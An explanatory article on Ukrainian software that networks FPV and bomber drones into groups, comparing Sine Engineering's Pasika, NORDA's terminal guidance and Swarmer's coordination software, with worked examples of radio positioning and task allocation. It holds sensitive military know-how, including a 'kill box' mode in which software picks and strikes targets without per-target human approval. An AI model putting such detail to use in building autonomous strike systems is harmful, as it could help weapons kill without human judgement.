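# Software that links Ukrainian drones into coordinated attack groups

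## What was reported, and why fly drones in groups?

Group control lets one operator or a small team direct several drones through one interface, while people still assign the tasks. Ukrainian companies and military units have developed it since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The software shows the drones on a digital map and handles routine parts of the flight, such as take-off, navigation and hovering, which would otherwise require a pilot for each drone. Ukrainian units use it to attack and to carry supplies.

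### The New York Times report

Many readers outside Ukraine first learned of the technology from *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone*, a long New York Times magazine article by C. J. Chivers published online on 31 December 2025. Chivers reported that software designers had networked several drones in one shared app. Pilots using such an app can pass control of a flying drone to one another (a handover) and organise drones into tightly sequenced attacks, in which one strike closely follows the last. Chivers described this as "a step toward computer-managed swarms", not as a working swarm.

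Besides the shared app, Chivers described drones that take off or hover without a pilot, work out their own position, navigate to an area, and recognise, track and strike a target. Ground brigades had weapons with some of these functions, as did air defence, intelligence and deep-strike units.

He based the article on 18 months of repeated visits to arms makers, test ranges and front-line units. That gives it more weight than a company's announcement, though parts still rest on what companies and soldiers told him. Ukrainian security rules allow soldiers to be identified only by a first name or call sign, so their accounts are hard for outsiders to check, and some of the performance figures come from manufacturers' sales pamphlets. For the shared app, The New York Times described a training session at which pilots fresh from the front practised with Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company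 Sine Engineering. The session is good evidence that the app worked on a test range, but weaker evidence of how it performs under fire.

Chivers reported that drones under full human control remained "far more abundant" than those with autonomous functions and caused most battlefield wounds. He knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a combat mission. Technicians, including a captain who integrates new technology into the Khartia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, told him that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle, limited in function and less accurate than weapons controlled by a skilled pilot. Eight months later, Kryzhanivska (2026) wrote in *Why Drone Producers Should Invest in Training Operators* that humans still conducted most drone operations and that this was changing only gradually.

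### FPV drones and their pilots

The main drone involved is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap aircraft. Its pilot wears goggles that show live video from the drone's camera and steers with a hand-held controller. Most FPV drones are quadcopters, with four rotors. Many carry explosives and destroy themselves when they hit the target, so soldiers and journalists also call them kamikaze drones. They can reach about 110 kilometres an hour, stop, hover and change direction, so a pilot can chase a vehicle or a running soldier. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimates that Ukraine produced close to three million of them in 2025, and Russia about two million.

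The New York Times reported that individual pilots fly nearly all short-range attack drones one at a time, and that each flight often takes more than 20 minutes. The pilot has to steer continuously by the picture in the goggles, and could lose the target or hit a tree by looking away to check on a second drone. One drone at a time may be good enough against a single truck, but when Russian infantry infiltrate in large numbers, some of them escape in the gap between one drone and the next.

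Pilots also differ greatly in skill, and an army cannot close that gap by buying more drones. According to Kryzhanivska, experienced operators routinely fly FPV missions at ranges of 15, 20 or even 25 kilometres, while a beginner may struggle to fly the same type of drone more than a few kilometres.

Even competent teams miss often. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak veteran, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on an FPV attack team in the Donbas region and described it in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). Parts failed, jamming cut the signal, a large tree could block it, and rain or darkness kept the drones on the ground. Jalopnik's summary of his account, *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*, put the overall success rate of the strike missions at around 20 to 30 per cent. At that rate a team needs between three and five flights, on average, for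 one success. The figure reflects one volunteer's experience in one sector and is more than a year old, so it can't be taken as an average for the whole army. Still, it explains why a commander would want the second and third drones already in the air when the first one fails.

### Jamming and terminal guidance

An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. A jammer breaks this link by flooding its frequencies with radio noise until the receivers can no longer pick out the signal. The picture breaks up, the commands stop arriving and the drone often crashes. Jamming can also block satellite navigation. According to The New York Times, jammers became standard around command bunkers and artillery positions, and also appeared on expensive equipment such as tanks, rocket launchers and air-defence systems. The link is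 therefore likely to fail near the most important targets. At long range, hills and the curve of the Earth also interfere with the radio signal.

One answer is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable and needs no radio. Another is terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the drone through the last part of its flight to a target that a person has marked.

Underdog, a small module from NORDA Dynamics, is an example of terminal guidance. It attaches to drones built by other manufacturers. The pilot flies the drone almost to its destination in the usual way, places a cursor over an object on the screen, sees a close-up and approves the attack. The software then tracks the object in the camera image and steers towards it without needing a radio signal. Early versions worked over the last 400 metres, and by the summer of 2025 this distance had grown to 2,000 metres. By the end of that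 year, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units.

Chivers watched a test in which an unarmed drone with the module chased a moving car across open fields for half an hour, and the driver could not shake it off. He noted the easy conditions: daylight, low speeds, no branches or power lines, and no other traffic. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, is less favourable. It cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". It had trouble with moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres away, which is hard to reconcile with a range of 2,000 metres. Manufacturers use different software, and NORDA updated its own repeatedly, which may explain some of the difference. Both accounts rely largely on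 what developers reported about their own work.

Terminal guidance also works only once the drone is close enough for its camera to find the target, and better software will not remove that limit. The head of another Ukrainian drone company said in 2024 that Russian forces were placing jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, so crews had difficulty keeping a connection from the moment of launch. A drone that crashes early in its flight never reaches the last two kilometres, where the guidance module would take over.

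Terminal guidance doesn't coordinate drones either. It steers each drone for the last seconds of its flight, but a pilot still has to fly the drone most of the way, and no drone adjusts to what the others are doing. In August 2026 NORDA and the American company Palladyne AI announced a plan to combine terminal guidance with coordination software. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Palladyne AI and NORDA Dynamics plan integration of swarm and terminal-guidance autonomy*, Underdog would guide each drone to its target, while Palladyne's SwarmOS would coordinate the drones without a central controller.

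### Too few soldiers and too few pilots

Ukraine is interested in group control largely because it is short of troops. In October 2026 some units were at only half strength, according to ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026), an Associated Press report. Official figures put the armed forces at about one million, but only a small fraction serve at the roughly 1,250-kilometre front. In March Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission and that about two million men were evading service. A deputy commander of the Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion in the east, told the agency that the unit barely had enough people and equipment to hold its current sector.

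Drone pilots come from the same limited population and take time to train. *Supporting and integrating Ukraine's unmanned systems training into Europe's Security Architecture* (Gill and Matlack, 2026) reports that Ukraine has trained tens of thousands of operators since the full-scale invasion. The Ministry of Defence counted more than 5,000 in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *More than 5,000 UAV Operators Trained for Ukrainian Defense Forces*. Given the estimated three million FPV drones for the same year, that is about 600 new drones per newly trained operator. The comparison is rough, since pilots from earlier years are still flying and one pilot uses up many drones, but it suggests that factories can produce drones much faster than schools can train people to fly them.

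None of these figures shows how many pilots Ukraine lacks. Gill and Matlack describe the staffing of unmanned systems as "chronically under-researched", and complaints about the pilot shortage are better documented than its size.

Russia is expanding its own drone forces. In April 2026, Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that they had grown to 101,000 people and that Moscow planned to reach 165,500 by the end of the year (Balachuk, 2026, *Russia plans to increase its unmanned systems forces to 165,000 personnel*). These are Ukrainian estimates of Russian forces, but Ukraine would find it difficult to match an increase of more than 60 per cent in nine months person for person, and would not need to if one operator could do the work of several.

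### Salvo, group control and swarm

News reports often use "swarm" for any large number of drones in the air at once. This usage covers three quite different arrangements, best distinguished by who or what decides each drone's task after launch.

In a salvo, crews launch many drones together on set routes, and the drones do not coordinate in flight. A familiar example is Russia's attacks with Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range drones that strike Ukrainian cities almost every night. In its basic form, a Shahed follows a route that its crew entered before launch. If air defences shoot one down, the others stay on their routes and none takes over its target. A salvo can be very large and very destructive without any of the software that Chivers described.

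Under group control, a person makes the decisions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes the process in *Multi-drone control* (2026). The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the chosen point without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between drones with a click, and flies by hand only in the last minutes. The ministry gives an example from cargo delivery, in which the Da Vinci Wolves, the battalion that was so short of people, doubled their deliveries within a month of using the system. The ministry did not publish the number of deliveries before or after, so the size of the gain is unclear. Attack units work in a similar way. Mukhina (2026) reported in *One pilot, five bombers* that Lasar's Group, a drone unit of the National Guard, has one operator run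 a whole raid by five bomber drones to save manpower. If one drone is lost, the operator has to decide what the other four should do.

In a swarm, the drones exchange information and divide or reassign tasks among themselves with little human direction. If six drones set out against six vehicles and one drone was shot down, the other five would work out which of them should attack which vehicle, without waiting for an order. A possible real case dates from May 2025, when a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist observed Russian forces using six drones with wings of different colours, apparently so that the drones could recognise one another. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones of this type a day, in test groups of two to six, and the drones could select targets without an operator's approval. The account gives more detail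 on how a single drone chooses a target than on how the group divides targets among its members, which is the defining feature of a swarm. Whether any drones in this war yet meet that definition is disputed.

The shared app in Chivers's article counts as group control, because people pass the drones to one another and choose the targets. This is hard to tell from video, where five drones that hit one building within a minute look much the same whether their routes were fixed before launch, an operator sent them in one by one, or software on the drones coordinated the order.

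## How do pilots share and hand over drones in one app?

Pasika, the app that front-line pilots practised with in Chivers's article, is made by Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, in western Ukraine. The name is Ukrainian for "apiary". Sine began in 2022 with five volunteers and had about 200 staff by March 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *First US Ukraine reconstruction fund investment officially revealed*. It mainly supplies other drone makers with radio links and with navigation equipment that works without satellites. Pasika needs both because it has to keep several drones in the air, each in a known place, while no pilot is steering them.

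The founders told Chivers that Pasika is neither an autonomous swarm nor an AI controller. However, Ukrainska Pravda's *US-Ukrainian fund invests in UAV components manufacturer* (2026) lists swarm control among Sine's specialities, and the company's own text in a trade listing, Commercial UAV News' *Sine Engineering*, advertises "swarm flight capabilities". In an interview with Cybernews, which the French aerospace association NAE promoted on its website, Sine's representatives said they were close to making swarms work on the battlefield but needed operators, "and a lot of them". The founders' description of Pasika is more accurate, because a group of drones that divided up its own tasks would need very few operators.

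### One flight from launch to attack

A flight with Pasika starts when people decide to launch a drone. Software then carries out the take-off and flies the drone to a waiting point, a place on the map where drones hover or circle until someone gives them a task. Nobody has to wear goggles or hold a controller during this part of the flight.

At the waiting point, the software keeps control and holds the drone in a hover. A basic FPV drone drifts with the wind or falls if its pilot lets go of the controls. Consumer camera drones, such as the Chinese-made Mavic, hold their position when the pilot releases the sticks, but outdoors they usually rely on satellite navigation to do so. In TNW's *Ukrainian drones to evade Russian jamming with new alternative to GPS* (2025), Sine's chief executive, Andriy Chulyk, said the aim was automation and controls similar to a Mavic's, so that flying takes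 less skill. A drone that can hold its position without satellites can also wait for a pilot, which the rest of the procedure requires.

When a target appears, a pilot takes control of one of the waiting drones, while the others stay under software control. The pilot can also pass the drone to a colleague who uses the same app. During this handover, the software only changes whose commands reach the drone. It does not choose the new pilot or the target.

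A handover between pilots lets someone whose drone has just hit its target or crashed take over one already in the air, instead of launching another and flying it out. It also lets a unit divide the work by skill. The software handles the long flight out, which beginners find hard, and a less experienced pilot can give the drone to a better one if the target is difficult, such as a vehicle moving under trees.

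A pilot who takes over a drone mid-flight has not seen the last few minutes of video and may not know which of two similar tree lines hides the vehicle, or which way the camera is facing. A shared map helps because it lets both pilots see where the drone is, but they still have to agree on what they are looking at. The drone must also accept commands from only one pilot at a time, because having two pilots send it commands would be worse than having none.

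Several drones can wait together, but each attack takes up one pilot because the pilot flies the final approach by hand. Three pilots can bring three drones in at almost the same time, from different directions if they choose. A single pilot with three drones has to attack with them one at a time, but when one attack ends, the next drone is already nearby. The "tightly sequenced" attacks described in The New York Times depend on people to time the strikes and on software to shorten the wait between them.

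Software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, can divide the work at about the same point: it brings several drones to an area before pilots take over, according to Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*

### How a drone finds its position by radio

The automatic part of the flight depends on knowing the drone's position, but jamming often blocks satellite navigation near the front. Sine instead uses radio positioning, which finds a drone's location from the travel times of radio signals to or from known points on the ground.

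According to TNW, each drone carries a module smaller than a playing card, which exchanges signals with a ground station and two beacons, all three at fixed, known coordinates. The module measures how long the signals take to travel, which TNW calls time of flight, and software uses the results to calculate the drone's position. The New York Times describes a slightly different method, which compares the signals' arrival times. Both methods rely on radio waves travelling at the speed of light, about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second).

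An invented example on a flat map shows how each method works. The ground station is at the origin, one beacon is 1.8 kilometres east of it, and the other is 2.4 kilometres north of it. The drone is 1.8 kilometres east and 2.4 kilometres north of the ground station.

| Known point | Kilometres east, north | Distance to the drone | Signal travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground station | 0, 0 | 3.0 km | 10 microseconds |
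| East beacon | 1.8, 0 | 2.4 km | 8 microseconds |
| North beacon | 0, 2.4 | 1.8 km | 6 microseconds |

#### Time of flight

A travel time of 10 microseconds puts the drone 3 kilometres from the ground station, since 10 × 300 metres is 3,000 metres. It gives no direction, so the drone could be anywhere on a circle with a radius of 3 kilometres. If x is the drone's distance east and y its distance north, the circle has the equation

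x² + y² = 9.

The signal from the east beacon takes 8 microseconds, which gives a circle of 2.4 kilometres around that beacon:

(x − 1.8)² + y² = 5.76.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes y and leaves 3.6x − 3.24 = 3.24, so x is 1.8. Putting this back into the first equation gives y² = 5.76, so y is 2.4 or −2.4. The two circles cross at two points, one north of the line between the ground station and the beacon and the other the same distance south of it.

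The north beacon shows which of the two crossings is the drone's position. It is 1.8 kilometres from the northern crossing and about 5.1 kilometres from the southern one, so its signal would take 6 microseconds to reach the northern crossing and about 17 to reach the southern one. A measured time of 6 microseconds means that the drone is at the northern crossing. An operator who already knew which side the drone was on would need only two known points, but the third makes that knowledge unnecessary and helps reveal a bad measurement.

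This calculation assumes that the travel time can be measured directly, which is difficult with a one-way signal because the drone's clock must agree almost perfectly with the clock on the ground. A clock that runs fast by one part in a million gains a microsecond every second, so after one second every distance is wrong by 300 metres.

One solution is to send the signal out and back. If the replying device is 3 kilometres away, the round trip takes 20 microseconds, plus a short delay before the device replies, which engineers can measure in advance and subtract. Half of the remaining time gives the distance. Only the clock that times the round trip affects the result, and in 20 microseconds the same faulty clock gains so little that the error is a few millimetres. TNW describes a module that exchanges signals with the ground, which fits this method, although the article does not explicitly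 describe a round trip.

#### Differences in arrival time

The other solution uses the differences between arrival times, so the drone does not need the travel times. The ground station and the beacons all transmit at the same instant, and the drone records when each signal arrives without knowing when it was sent. In the example, the signal from the east beacon arrives 2 microseconds before the one from the ground station, so the drone is 600 metres closer to the beacon. If the drone's clock is wrong, both arrival times are wrong by the same amount, and the error disappears when the software subtracts one from the other. The clocks of the ground station and the beacons must still be synchronised.

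A single time difference leaves many possible positions. A drone directly between the two transmitters, 1.2 kilometres from the ground station and 0.6 kilometres from the east beacon, would record the same 2-microsecond difference. So would a drone anywhere else on a curve that runs through that point and the drone's true position. The curve is one branch of a hyperbola, the set of points whose distances to two fixed points differ by a fixed amount.

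The north beacon supplies another curve. Its signal arrives 4 microseconds before the ground station's, so the drone is 1.2 kilometres closer to it. If r is the unknown distance to the ground station, the distances to the beacons are r − 0.6 and r − 1.2. Writing down the three circles and subtracting them from one another, as before, gives

x = r/3 + 0.8 and y = r/2 + 0.9.

The drone must also lie on the circle x² + y² = r². The only positive value of r that satisfies all these conditions is 3, which gives the correct position of 1.8 kilometres east and 2.4 kilometres north. Some other arrangements of transmitters can give two positive values of r, and the system then needs another transmitter or a rough idea of where the drone is.

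With this method, the drone needs signals from three beacons to find its two coordinates on a flat map, because the time of transmission is also unknown. Finding its height in the same way would take a fourth signal, which is why a satellite navigation receiver normally needs four satellites. Height makes little difference to the map position when the drone is far from the ground station. At a height of 100 metres and a horizontal distance of 3 kilometres, the straight line to the station is less than 2 metres longer than the distance on the map.

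The same mathematics works in reverse, with the drone transmitting and several receivers on the ground comparing arrival times.

#### How accurate the position is

Radio waves travel so fast that small timing errors matter. An error of 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in a one-way travel time changes the calculated distance by about 3 metres. In a round trip, the same error changes it by 1.5 metres because the software halves the total.

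Depending on where the beacons stand, the error in the final position can be much larger than the error in either distance. In the example, the directions from the drone to the two beacons form a right angle. If both distances are wrong by up to 3 metres, the circles still cross within about 4 metres of the true position. When the beacons lie in nearly the same direction, the circles run almost parallel where they cross, so a small change in either one moves the crossing a long way. At an angle of 10 degrees, the same 3-metre errors can move it by about 34 metres. Two beacons 2 kilometres apart would form that angle for a drone 11.5 kilometres away. Ukrainian troops can normally place beacons only on their own side of the front, so when a drone flies far beyond it, all the beacons are behind the drone and its calculated position becomes less accurate the farther it flies.

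An error of 30 metres is acceptable when a drone only has to reach a field and hover, as long as other drones stay farther away than that. It is far too large for hitting a truck. Even a perfect system would locate only the drone, not the truck, which sends no timing signals. Someone has to find the target in the camera picture, which is another reason a pilot takes over for the attack.

#### Which method does Sine use?

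It is unclear from the published accounts whether Sine's system compares the arrival times of signals from synchronised transmitters or times a signal out and back. TNW wrote that the approach was "inspired by" time-of-flight methods that tracked aircraft long before satellite navigation, which could refer to either. Loran-C, a radio navigation system from the decades after the Second World War, used the first method, while other aircraft equipment of the period used the second. In its text for Commercial UAV News, Sine offers "GPS-denied navigation" without explaining how it works.

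TNW also overstates the difference between time of flight and GPS. GPS uses signal travel times too, and the main difference is that its transmitters orbit about 20,000 kilometres up instead of being on the ground nearby.

The two articles were published nearly eleven months apart, so Sine may have changed its method in between, or one of the journalists may have simplified it. The difference would matter most for a large group of drones. If every drone has to exchange signals with every beacon, radio traffic grows with each drone that joins, whereas beacons can serve any number of drones with one set of signals if the drones only listen. Having the drones only listen would suit an app that is supposed to keep dozens of them waiting, but that isn't evidence that Sine built it that way.

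### The training session

At the training session Chivers watched, the pilots worked with groups of two and three drones. They also practised a massed attack, flying the drones by hand.

The article says Pasika can manage "dozens" of drones before the attack phase, far more than the session demonstrated. The two figures describe different things. While drones fly to a waiting point or hover there, software steers them, so one more drone adds little to a pilot's work. But an attack needs a pilot's full attention, so if 24 drones were waiting and three pilots were available, only three drones could attack at once, and using all 24 would take eight rounds. Drones held for later rounds would have to stay in the air while their batteries ran down.

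"Dozens" is therefore a plausible number of drones waiting in a queue, but it is not evidence that one person can attack with that many.

The session also suggests that development was quick. Reconnaissance drones were already using Sine's positioning module in February 2025, but tests on FPV drones had begun only the month before. Chulyk told TNW that he expected to see FPV drones with the module on the battlefield "in the near future". Chivers's account of soldiers training with Pasika appeared before the end of 2025.

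### Sine's growth in 2026

In March 2026 Sine became the first company to receive money from the US-Ukraine Reconstruction Investment Fund, which the two governments set up in April 2025. The fund had received more than 200 applications. Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko did not reveal the amount, but said that more than 150 Ukrainian makers of drones and interceptors (drones that bring down other aircraft) were using Sine's components, Ukrainska Pravda reported. By October around 200 makers were using them, according to Culverwell (2026), in *Ukraine's Sine Engineering launches joint defense tech initiative with Finland*.

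These figures show that Sine's equipment is common in Ukrainian drones, but they are much weaker evidence that pilots use Pasika. A manufacturer may buy a Sine module for its radio link or its navigation and sell the drone to a unit whose pilots fly one at a time. The figures also count companies rather than drones, so a workshop that builds a hundred drones a month counts as much as a factory that builds tens of thousands.

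Sine is still developing the technology behind the app. On 22 October it announced a research programme in Finland for communications, navigation and onboard autonomy, and said it hoped to have 100 people there by the end of the year, 80 per cent of them engineers. Culverwell reported that the company had earlier said it was looking abroad because Ukraine was short of radio engineers. Sine expects the two governments to include the programme in the drone agreement they signed in September.

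Two weeks later the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said it was working with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, to expand the use of group control. The flight the ministry described closely resembles one with Pasika, but that alone does not show that Sine was the supplier.

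## What does Swarmer's software decide for itself?

The crew gives a group of drones an area and a goal, and software from the Ukrainian-American company Swarmer decides which drone does what, and when. Whether the software also picks the targets depends on how the crew uses it. Pasika automates less of the work. A person chooses which drone attacks and then flies it to the target by hand.

Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's founder and chief executive, led artificial intelligence work at Ring, Amazon's smart doorbell company, before the full-scale invasion. In The Vertical Space's *#95 Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer*, a podcast interview from mid-2025, he recalled an early conversation in a restaurant, where he asked drone pilots to imagine attacking a building together, able to pause time whenever they needed to talk. At first they insisted they never worked as a group. After half an hour they had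 found many things worth coordinating, such as who should bring which explosive. But agreeing on a single point would take ten minutes, so they never tried in a real attack.

Kupriienko said computers need about 15 milliseconds, regardless of the group's size. That is hard to accept as stated, because the drones first have to exchange data by radio, and he named the communication network as a main difficulty with large groups.

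Kupriienko does not count group control as swarming. He also does not think a swarm has to fly in formation, but generals asked about formations so often that he eventually told his engineers to add some.

### The parts of the system

Swarmer makes software for other companies' drones. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, lists three parts of the software. An operating system carries data securely between the drones and the crew. An AI engine coordinates the group's behaviour. The crew uses a planning interface to prepare the mission, define targets and authorise the use of force.

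Swarmer's best-known product name is Styx, but its meaning has changed. Militarnyi's *Drone swarm technology is being developed in Ukraine*, relaying a Reuters report, used it for the whole system that would join drones into an autonomous network. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), Styx is the AI that coordinates the aircraft. By the time Swarmer prepared to sell shares to the public, Styx covered only command and control, while the software for autonomy and collaboration was called MINAS and the drone's operating system was called TRIDENT, according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration Filing summary* (2026).

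A drone that carries Swarmer's software may decide nothing for itself, because the company also sells its operating system without the coordination software. In MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Alex Fink, Swarmer's president, said that the basic product, Swarmer OS, encrypts messages and streams video to several viewers but "does not include any autonomy". Meta Bureau, a drone maker in Kyiv, had ordered about 16,000 licences and chosen the full autonomy package for only some of its drones, with an option to upgrade the rest later.

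Swarmer relies on outside suppliers for jam-resistant radios, terminal guidance and navigation without satellites. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that adapting the system to a new type of drone takes a few weeks to a few months. The system usually includes a smartphone-sized device, according to InternetUA's *Українська технологія для запуску роїв дронів зацікавила Пентагон* (2026), which retells a Forbes article.

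### A mission with three drones

In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal described the software's use in combat, and Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces long passages of the article. The article relies mainly on Kupriienko and a senior Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times. Both know the system well, but neither is neutral.

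A typical group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, and it often targets a Russian trench. Cherevko (2025) reported in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* that the bombers are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades. Unlike an explosive FPV drone, a bomber can attack more than once.

A planner, a navigator and an operator run the mission, which would conventionally need nine people. The operator sets the zone where the drones will look for an enemy position. Kupriienko said a crew can also close off parts of the map, such as areas where friendly air defences shoot at anything that flies. Within those limits, the software works out the flight paths and keeps the drones from colliding.

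The reconnaissance drone sends back video of the zone and maps a route for the bombers. It may not arrive exactly where the crew intended. In one project, Kupriienko said, the engineers expected the navigation system to be off by about 300 metres, so they designed the targeting stage to handle that error.

Once the group has a target and an order to engage, the software chooses which bomber acts and when it releases its bombs. The choice depends on each bomber's distance from the target, remaining battery power and remaining munitions. The crew can't supervise this second by second because the operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, a restriction meant to reduce the effect of jamming. The operator can abort the mission, but the order could reach the drones up to a minute late if the same restriction applies to it.

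The drones keep attacking until they detect that they have destroyed the target. This may be their most difficult decision, since damage to a trench is hard to judge from the air, especially at night. A few months before the Journal's report, Kupriienko complained that developers had trained computer vision on "cats from the internet" and that nothing yet worked on the battlefield.

### Who picks the target?

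Accounts of the same missions differ on this point. Cherevko wrote that the reconnaissance drone identifies the target. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the drone's video. The Journal wrote that the operator gives "the command to engage when it is spotted", which could mean that the operator gives the order either on seeing the target or in advance.

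Part of the explanation may be that Swarmer offers two ways of working. In one, which Kupriienko calls "seek and hit", the drones search an area while a person watches the video and marks each target. The software then chooses which drone attacks. If one drone carries a payload for infantry and another carries one for vehicles, it sends the drone suited to the target.

In the other mode, the "kill box", an officer draws a zone on the map, perhaps 500 metres by 500 metres, and takes responsibility for there being no civilians or friendly troops inside. The drones then find and attack targets in the zone without a person approving each one. In this mode the software selects the targets as well as matching drones to them, whereas in the first mode it only does the matching.

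The trench missions look more like seek and hit, if the operator did approve the targets. In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) also describe an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. Fink, the Swarmer president quoted above, has a commercial interest in stressing human control. In InternetUA's account, the operator has even more control and can release munitions at will, whereas in the Journal's account the drones choose the moment. Different settings or customers could explain the difference, but the published descriptions don't show whether they do.

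Kupriienko said Swarmer keeps people in the seek-and-hit mode for safety and because operators want to feel in control. Some operators had worried that if drones flew themselves, the army would no longer need pilots and would send them to the trenches. Swarmer therefore lets an operator take over a drone at the destination and carry out the strike by hand.

### A choice between two bombers

Swarmer has not published its algorithm. The rule below is an invented example of how software could choose based on distance, battery and munitions.

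Two bombers are hovering at different distances from a trench. Either one would need a minute over the trench and then five minutes to fly home.

| | Flight time to the trench | Battery left | Bombs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber A | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 5 |
| Bomber B | 2.5 minutes | 20 minutes | 25 |

The software first rules out any bomber that cannot reach the trench, attack and get home on its remaining battery. It then sends whichever of the others can arrive first. Bomber A needs 7 minutes of power and has 8, while bomber B needs 8.5 and has 20. Both have enough, and A is closer, so A attacks first and B follows.

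If the operator takes two minutes to approve the target while both drones hover, Bomber A has six minutes of power left and no longer passes the battery check. The software sends it home and gives the attack to Bomber B, so no one on the crew has to notice the problem.

If the rule instead required the first attack to involve at least ten bombs, B would go first from the start. So whoever writes the rule makes part of the decision before the drones take off.

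### How a group can divide its tasks

When there are several drones and several tasks, sending the nearest drone to each task can produce a poor result. Researchers call the problem of deciding which drone does which task "task allocation". In another invented example, two drones have to photograph two bridges, and the flight times are as follows.

| | Bridge 1 | Bridge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
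| Drone B | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

If drone A takes bridge 1, the one nearest to it, drone B has to fly to bridge 2, and their flight times add up to 11 minutes. Swapping the bridges cuts the total to six minutes.

A central planner can easily find the better answer. One computer, on the ground or on a drone, collects the flight times, compares possible pairings and sends out the orders. Ten drones and ten tasks can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, but standard algorithms find the best one without checking them all. However, every drone has to stay in contact with the planner, and the orders stop if jamming cuts the planner off or someone destroys it.

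Drones can also divide the work by exchanging bids. If each drone bids its flight time and the lowest bid wins, drone A wins bridge 1 with a bid of two minutes, and the pair ends up with the 11-minute plan. The result improves if each drone instead bids the extra time it would need to reach the other bridge, and the highest bid wins. For bridge 1, A bids one minute and B bids six, so B wins, A flies to bridge 2, and the total falls to six minutes. Larger groups may need several rounds of bidding.

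Drones can run an auction without an auctioneer if each one keeps a list of the best bids it has received and passes the list to its neighbours until all the lists agree. If a message is lost, two drones may each record themselves as the winner and fly to the same bridge.

*Task Assignment in Variable Capacity Drone Swarms Using Dynamically Stable Matching* (Ventresca, 2025), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, deals with assignment over unreliable links of this kind. In stable matching, each drone has a ranking of the tasks and each task has a ranking of the drones. An assignment is stable if no drone and task would both get a higher-ranked partner by being paired with each other. If the rankings in the example follow flight time, drone A and bridge 1 are at the top of each other's rankings, so the stable assignment pairs them, even though it is the slower, 11-minute one. Stability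 helps to stop drones from repeatedly swapping tasks, but it does not guarantee the shortest total flight time.

Swarmer has not disclosed whether its software uses a central planner or bids. Its public statements make a planner on one of the drones unlikely. Kupriienko defined a swarm as a group with no leader and no single point of failure, in which every member has full information about the others (Kryzhanivska 2026, in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*). Such drones could divide up tasks without bidding, because if they all hold the same data, each can run the same calculation and reach the same assignment independently. An entry in SP-Edge, a company database, fits this reading, since it describes drones that plan their own actions and predict what the others will do. This approach requires a lot of communication, and Cherevko reported that at one stage Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information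 that they overloaded their network.

### Losses and enemy fire

When a drone runs low on battery, the software can give its task to another. Kupriienko said that if a drone crashes or is shot down, the remaining drones take over its role or approach the target from different angles.

A group of three has little to redistribute if it loses a drone. If one bomber is lost, the other can carry on with the bombs it has. Losing the only reconnaissance drone would be more serious because the operator relies on its video. Swarmer has not said publicly whether a bomber could replace it.

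Human intervention also gets harder as the group grows. Kupriienko pointed out that a pilot can take control of one faulty drone, but nobody can take over 25 at once. The engineers therefore have to prepare the system for lost radio contact, navigation errors and malfunctioning payloads.

*Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that the software had no defensive capability and could not take evasive action under fire. Around mid-2024, Swarmer asked Ukrainian soldiers how they trained people to stop incoming drones, hoping to design flight paths that would be harder to counter. The soldiers' method was to fire every weapon they had, which gave the engineers little help in designing such paths.

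Fink and Westlake write that software helps to select a drone by its location, its payload and its chances of survival. The 2025 descriptions don't mention chances of survival, which suggests the software has changed since then. Sending the drone most likely to survive could reduce losses, but this is a different ability from dodging fire.

### From mines to FPV drones

Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm* described the first combat version of Swarmer's Styx software as limited to simple operations. Ukrainian forces first used the technology to lay mines, around the autumn of 2024, and later used it to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. Mine-laying is probably easier to automate because the crew knows before launch where each drone has to go. In a strike, a person or a machine must first find the target, which may have moved.

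The published group sizes mix combat use, tests and plans:

| Drones in one group | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|
| 3 | The usual number in combat, September 2025 |
| 8 | The most that the officer reported from combat, September 2025 |
| 10 or more | FPV groups that Swarmer was preparing for operational use, May 2026 |
| 25 | The largest test, September 2025 |
| 100 | A test in preparation, September 2025 |
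| 690 | The software's theoretical limit, mid-2025 and May 2026 |

The largest figure, 690 drones, is the least informative. Kupriienko called it a "mathematical limitation" in mid-2025 and said the company would deal with it when it got there. Kryzhanivska repeated the figure a year later as the current maximum, but there is no sign that anyone had flown a group that large. Swarmer also does not appear to have published a result from the test of 100 drones. If every drone must keep track of every other, that test would be much harder than the one with 25, because 25 drones form 300 pairs and 100 drones form 4,950.

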